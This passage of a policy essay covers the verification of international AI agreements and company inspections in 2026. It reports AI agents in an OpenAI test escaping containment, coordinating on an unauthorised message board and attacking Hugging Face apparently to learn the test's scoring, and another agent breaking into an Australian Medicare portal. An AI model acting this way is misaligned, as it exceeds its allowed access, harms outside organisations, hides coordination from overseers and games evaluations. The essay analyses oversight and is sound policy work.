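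Daley also wants independent teams to test claims about evasion under conditions agreed in advance. The teams should be openly funded but should not publish instructions for cheating. Daley wants the two sides to develop and test the equipment together before their negotiating positions become fixed. There are precedents for this. In 1988 American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites in the Joint Verification Experiments, which Panda uses to illustrate his essay. An international group of scientists also spent two decades testing methods that later went into the 1996 test-ban treaty, though Daley notes that AI negotiators will not have that long.

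The cycle he describes is plausible but not inevitable. In 1987 the prospect of Soviet inspectors in American factories made the United States ask for less access, and the two sides then signed the INF Treaty. That worked because negotiators could fall back on counting missiles at known bases. Negotiators of an AI agreement would have a similar option if they were content to count chips, but probably not if they wanted to know what every model could do.

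### Automatic triggers

Andersson Sundén and his co-authors at Uppsala propose a new international inspectorate, organised much like the OPCW. It would constantly monitor electricity data, chip exports, cloud computing use and any data that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely and other sites when something looked wrong. In the team's data on 33 treaties, international inspectorates used remote monitoring eight or nine times as often as states that inspected each other.

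The most original part of Andersson Sundén and colleagues' plan is to let unusual patterns of computing trigger challenge inspections automatically. No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and governments are especially reluctant to accuse a country with a powerful ally. With an automatic trigger, nobody would have to make an accusation or reveal secret intelligence. If such inspections happened often enough, they might also seem less hostile, as with the IAEA's access under the Additional Protocol.

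The plan does not specify how sensitive the triggers should be. Suppose the inspectorate checks 500 data centres every week and wrongly flags an innocent one 1% of the time. It would get 260 false alarms a year, more than the number of industrial sites the OPCW normally inspects. If there were one real violation a year, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be genuine. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would reduce false alarms to 26 a year, but the system would probably miss more violations. Staff could respond to most alarms by asking for records, and visit only if the answer was inadequate.

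Even with an automatic trigger, a government could also still turn inspectors away, and others would then have to decide how to respond, as they have had to with Iran. The trigger helps with the reluctance to accuse, which was only one of the reasons challenge inspections went unused.

Staffing would be difficult too. The Uppsala team puts an IAEA or OPCW inspector's pay at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while a senior engineer at a leading AI company may earn between $500,000 and $3 million. The companies under inspection would be the most likely to hire the inspectors away. AI systems also change every 6 to 24 months, so the inspectorate would have to keep rewriting its procedures.

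### Sabotage as an alternative

Some researchers doubt that states would wait for inspections before acting against a rival's AI project. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state would try to disable such a project if it threatened to give the rival lasting dominance. The state could begin by spying and covertly interfering with training, move on to cyberattacks against data centres, and finally bomb them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They reasoned that a government would have little reason to seek dominance if it expected to fail. They also advised building data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

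The argument explains how restraint might arise without either trust or a treaty that somebody could break. It also fits some of the history, since Israel and the United States attacked nuclear projects they thought too dangerous to leave alone.

Critics have replied that a state cannot deter AI development it cannot observe. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold warned that outsiders might overlook a breakthrough that needed little new hardware, or mistake a harmless project for a threatening one and attack it. Nuclear retaliation would normally follow an unmistakable event, but a government attacking a rival's AI project would have to act on an estimate of the rival's progress. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answered that nuclear deterrence also involves vague limits, and that large-scale AI research by AI systems could serve as a recognisable danger sign.

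Another objection is that destroying a data centre would only delay a project, because a backup of the weights could survive elsewhere and the people who built the model would still know how to build another. An attack could also start a war between nuclear powers. A government that feared sabotage might scatter its AI work or move it underground, much as Iraq hid its nuclear programme after the Osirak raid, and this would make rivals even more suspicious.

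Sabotage requires much of the same information as inspection and tends to make that information harder to get. The threat of sabotage could persuade a government to admit inspectors if the government believed a clean report would protect it. But inspectors would also learn where the important machines were, and Iran was bombed at sites that inspectors had visited for years. The draft superintelligence treaty is meant to combine the two approaches. Its members may disrupt a forbidden project, but verification and ordinary pressure such as sanctions come first.

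### The September 2026 expert proposals

In September 2026 The Straits Times published a Reuters report, *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, on proposals from two participants in a dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The proposals come from Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, which gives an American and a Chinese view of acceptable military uses of AI. The recommendations are separate but share a theme, and neither government has publicly endorsed them.

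Melanie Sisson of Brookings argued that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed banning AI from deciding to use nuclear weapons or from attacking nuclear command systems by itself. He also wanted a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries could not use the same phrase for very different levels of autonomy.

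Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive system might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. This danger would grow if governments routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, because accidents would then be hard to distinguish from deliberate sabotage. But a hotline helps only if the other side answers, and Chinese officials refused American calls during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023.

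Despite the "nuclear-style" label, the Reuters report mentions no inspectors, chip tracking or declarations of training runs. The hotline is a confidence-building measure. A rule on human control would limit governments, but an outsider could hardly check compliance, because a weapon that waits for a person's approval may look identical to one that does not. Shih and colleagues come closer to an inspection plan, discussing how to turn broad goals for AI into specific claims that the United States and China could check, and how the two countries might develop the tools together.

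## Has secrecy brought outside pressure on AI developers?

Outsiders had some access to AI companies before the scandals of 2026. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes voluntary agreements with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), two government bodies that test models. CAISI found two previously unknown flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. Its testers could take control about half the time by combining the flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic also published the results of safety tests they had run on each other's public models. Both had relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the tests, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

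No exposed secret forced either company to do this. Both had something to gain, since outsiders found faults that the companies could then repair. So the incidents of 2026 count as a cause of inspection only if outsiders afterwards got more than this, such as access that a company would have preferred to refuse.

### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test escaped onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from each other. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

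Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, and the public learned of this before the end of the month. That was prompt if counted from 20 July, but late if counted from the warning signs that some OpenAI teams had reportedly seen weeks earlier. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026). The public evidence doesn't settle whether OpenAI missed the signs, which would be a failure of monitoring, or noticed them and kept quiet, which would be closer to concealment.

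OpenAI let in three outside investigators, two from METR and one from another non-profit. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had two days on site at first and six in all. (The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.) To read 70,000 messages in six eight-hour days, each of the three would have had to read about eight a minute. The team instead gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which the team admitted in its report had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". UNSCOM also began in Iraq with a handful of people, but it could choose its own sites and return without an invitation.

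In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI, and Bonta began a formal investigation and subpoenaed the company for evidence. In a later complaint, which the Vanguard quotes from the news site CyberScoop, Bonta says OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If that is accurate, OpenAI withheld evidence that an official had demanded, which is the closest either of the two main cases comes to concealment.

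Bonta sued on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports his claim that the breach was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. OpenAI replied that it had published a detailed technical report, commissioned the independent one and notified the organisations affected. No court has yet tested the allegations.

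### The Medicare portal

Early on 19 June, Australian time, another OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament on 23 November.

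OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, while reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. So OpenAI took up to 54 days to notice the breach and at least another 29 to tell the agency. Only the second period was late disclosure, because OpenAI could not report the breach before noticing it, though it was responsible for not noticing it sooner.

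OpenAI's email described a "security vulnerability" and went to an inbox for public tip-offs. Staff found it about 36 hours later, during a daily sweep. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. The messages also show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach in late September, so the government caused part of the delay in informing the public.

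OpenAI may have been following a routine suited to a different problem. Its *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws the company finds in other people's software, and the default is to report them privately, preferably to the owner's security address. This ordinary confidentiality protects users, because publishing an unrepaired flaw would help attackers. But the Medicare email reported a break-in by OpenAI's own agent, which the government needed to know about even if the flaw itself was minor.

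Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He now thought it better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach might never have come to light without OpenAI's email. By then the company had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and was spending over $500,000 a day to search some 50 petabytes of records.

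The breach led to a government task force, a review of official computer systems and more support for AI safety legislation planned for 2027. The government is also considering compulsory reporting of AI-related cyber incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. None of these measures would send Australian inspectors into OpenAI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was Parliament's preferred witness but declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026).

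### Secrecy, harm or disclosure

Several of the new powers over AI companies were not responses to these events. The European Commission's powers to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face breach, but a law passed in 2024 had set that date. Illinois enacted its law on AI audits before the breach, and California's law on frontier AI dates from 2025. In September, the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed an inquiry into AI companies, but Axios reported that it had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach, which would mean the disclosure did not prompt it.

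Concern about what the models could do probably explains more of this early activity than any discovery of hidden work. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the order as an apparent reaction to the models' cybersecurity risks.

The Hugging Face breach clearly influenced later events. Hawley and Bonta both cited it. On 16 September, OpenAI published new rules for disclosing incidents, promising to favour openness "even when significance is uncertain", according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The Australian public had not yet heard about Medicare, so its anger cannot explain those rules. But the breach involved both serious harm and doubts about what OpenAI had known, and the dates cannot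 show which had more influence. It was probably the harm, since hundreds of agents attacking another company would have alarmed legislators even if OpenAI had announced it within the hour.

Late disclosure mattered more in Australia. OpenAI said the agent had reached no personal health records, and Kwon called the breach "not super-sophisticated". Albanese complained specifically about the delay, which compulsory reporting is meant to remedy. This is the best evidence from 2026 that secrecy itself creates a demand for openness, though the demand was only for earlier warnings, which fall well short of inspection.

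Voluntary disclosure also brought pressure. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of at least 80 incidents in which, his office says, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents. OpenAI complains that he has singled it out for a problem that every major AI company has found. A company could conclude that it is safer to search its records less thoroughly. Iraq's leaders similarly worried that any new confession would prolong the sanctions. Anthropic told the Australian inquiry that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites, but an answer like that is only as reliable as the search behind it. Silence is risky too, because outsiders may find the incidents anyway, and Reuters notes that AI companies disclosed some breakouts only after independent researchers had discovered them.

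The clearest example of secrecy alone producing a demand for openness involves the US government. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 on the government's unpublished rules for frontier models, which smaller AI companies objected to. The following month, a coalition asked the White House to publish its framework for reviewing frontier models, arguing in ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) that Congress needed it to write legislation. No accident or leak had prompted the request. However, the coalition wanted a document, and it could not compel the White House to release one.

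### The promise of employee-like access

Anthropic pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, and Altman matched the pledge on 12 September, promising them "employee-like access". Rivalry and the recent breaches probably both contributed to these pledges. But Anthropic was turning away another outside evaluator at about the same time. On 10 September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that the company had declined to let AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. The decision caused concern inside the British government, but AISI relies on voluntary agreements, so it could not insist.

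By mid-October, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems at Anthropic, roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but can require narrow redactions. METR may publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

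Anthropic gives other evaluators less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a company risk report and needs permission to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier for evaluators who will see more than SecureBio does and can publish without approval.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the day California sued. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* interprets the announcement as an admission that political pressure had forced the company to act. That overstates the sentence it quotes, in which OpenAI wrote only that the assessments also help to meet its commitments under a White House accord. The lawsuit is unlikely to have prompted the agreements, because negotiating with four organisations takes longer than a day, but Bonta's investigation had been under way since September.

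The largest of the four projects belongs to Apollo Research, a company that studies whether AI models deceive their developers. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether training rewards models for undermining human control, and whether models used within OpenAI have tried to undermine it. According to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026), OpenAI can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unfavourable.

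METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. It can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed a broader survey. Transluce, a research laboratory, has six weeks to examine the tests OpenAI applies after training, and it cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, and its main audience will be OpenAI's researchers. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, compares Goodfire's role to contract work. He also points out that none of the four evaluators will check whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments, which he considers an evaluator's main job.

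Conversations with staff are the most sensitive part of the arrangement. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo's team can talk to. If anyone else approaches the team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. If an engineer told an assessor that a monitoring system had been switched off for a week, Apollo could publish this only with independent proof or OpenAI's formal confirmation. If OpenAI declined to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

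Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, complains in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She adds that employees help outsiders find blind spots. OpenAI responds that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

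OpenAI's recent conduct may discourage employees from talking even where the rules allow it. It dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Zvi doesn't judge whether the dismissals were justified, but expects them to make others more cautious. All three regard the November terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. Whether employees can talk freely matters for verification, because whistleblowers and interviews are among the few methods AI inspectors could use now.

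### Who chooses, and what follows a refusal

On 29 September Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. Each company promised internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that the document imposes no penalties, names no auditors and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance.

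A state audit law makes the check compulsory, though it usually leaves the company to hire the auditor, as with financial accounts. The EU's powers are stronger. The European Commission can demand documents from the maker of a general-purpose model and, if these are not enough, examine the model itself or appoint experts to do so. A company that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the law exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market, so the Commission might struggle to use these powers on experimental models like those that attacked Hugging Face.

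| Arrangement | Who chooses the inspector | What the company must show | What becomes public | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | Roughly what its own risk assessors see | METR's findings, with narrow redactions | METR can object publicly |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | Agreed models, records and staff | Reports on agreed subjects, with redactions | Apollo can explain what it could not assess |
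| White House accord | The company | Whether its controls work | No set form of public report | No legal penalty |
| State audit law | Usually the company, within legal rules | Usually, compliance with its safety plan | Usually a summary or redacted report | Usually civil penalties |
| EU information request | The Commission | Documents and, if needed, the model | Little, because of confidentiality rules | Fines |
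| California's subpoena | The attorney general | Evidence relevant to the investigation | What reaches open court | A court can order compliance |

Companies give the most detailed access under arrangements they can most easily end. METR's staff probably learn more in a week at Anthropic than a regulator could from a file of documents. But METR is there because Anthropic invited it, and the only sanction listed in the table against the company is bad publicity. In California, by contrast, Bonta can punish a refusal, but after two months of investigation he complained that he still had little beyond what OpenAI had already published.

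By early December 2026 most of this was still unfinished. In November METR had published an assessment of how much Anthropic uses AI to speed up its own development. NPR reports that the assessment raised concern in the field and led to calls for regulation, so at least one evaluator has published something uncomfortable for its host. OpenAI's assessors had barely started. Even if Apollo began on the day of the announcement, its four months would not end until March 2027.

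The accord's deadlines had also not yet passed. Its signatories met administration officials on 3 December and agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027 and would "aim" to have board committees meet by then. Australia had not yet legislated, and US legislators were debating a bill to require independent security audits of the most powerful models.

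Compulsory reporting would also depend on how a law defined an incident. California's 2025 law gives frontier developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, but the definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk. A break-in at a portal for medical statistics might not qualify. Bonta's lawsuit relies on older laws against unfair business practices and public nuisance.

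### Washington and Beijing

Governments have asked less of each other than of companies. In September 2026 political leaders called for control of frontier models, but the call did not require any government to admit inspectors. The same month, the United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and a channel for urgent messages about AI incidents. Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping still had to work out the channel's details when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November.

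Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that day that AI had "some bad elements" and needed careful handling, but that the United States opposed any global regulation that would control or stifle it. Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety and keep the technology under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, had called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" the day before. Xi's remarks no more commit China to inspection than Trump's commit the United States, because a government can favour human control of AI without letting foreigners verify it.

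The incident channel is a confidence-building measure. If an American company's AI agent broke into the network of a Chinese power company, Washington could use the channel to say that this was an accident, which might prevent retaliation. Beijing would have to decide whether to believe the message without being able to examine the agent's records, question the engineers or check whether anyone had ordered the attack. The channel also would not limit what either country builds.

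Even an honest message could arrive too late, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. A government cannot warn another about an incident that its own companies have missed or not disclosed, so the channel needs domestic reporting rules to work well. Those rules should be much easier to agree on because they would not require either country to admit the other's inspectors.

The Hugging Face breach came two months before the dialogue and may have encouraged it, although both governments had other reasons to talk, including AI's possible use in biological weapons. Neither government responded to the breach by demanding to inspect the other's laboratories. ANI's *Trump Opposes Global Superintelligence Regulations at APEC Meeting* reports that four days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting sensitive technologies, infrastructure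 and supply chains. Australia was one of the nine, so its complaint against OpenAI had evidently not weakened its interest in helping the United States keep AI technology from others.

### The case for keeping secrets

The risk of theft is the strongest reason for secrecy. Every outsider with a login is another person whom a thief or a foreign intelligence service can bribe or deceive. This risk justifies Anthropic's refusal to show METR the design of its models, and the requirement that evaluators use company hardware. It does not justify hiding incidents, because a thief gains nothing from knowing when an agent broke into a portal or when the company found out.

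Secrecy can also protect people from attack while engineers repair a flaw. That is a reason to keep the flaw from the public for a time, but OpenAI kept the Medicare flaw from the agency that had to fix it. Kwon's argument about incomplete facts is also weak, because even though an early warning may be wrong, the agency could have started its own checks four weeks sooner.

Trade secrets are harder to separate from safety. A training method may be valuable to competitors and also be the reason a model misbehaves, so an evaluator who cannot see it may miss the cause. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what reviewers published because they feared leaks, though Anthropic later made concessions. Letting evaluators see secrets without publishing them solves part of the problem. Readers still have to trust the redactions, because outsiders cannot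 easily check OpenAI's promise not to remove a finding merely for being unfavourable. An arbitrator who could read the full report would help, but neither the company nor the evaluator should choose the arbitrator alone.

Governments also argue that openness could make them lose their lead. Trump presents regulation as a threat to American leadership in AI, and officials may also fear that publishing their tests would show companies, or China, how to pass them. The coalition replies in its letter that public oversight of the government is essential, especially for a technology of growing importance. The White House could meet part of that demand by giving the framework to Congress in confidence, as the IAEA did when it showed its Board satellite images of North Korea in a closed meeting.

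A company that discloses information alone takes a risk, because its rivals can learn from its reports and prosecutors can quote them. A duty to disclose that applied to every American developer would remove most of that disadvantage at home, but it wouldn't reduce the disadvantage against a Chinese competitor that published less.
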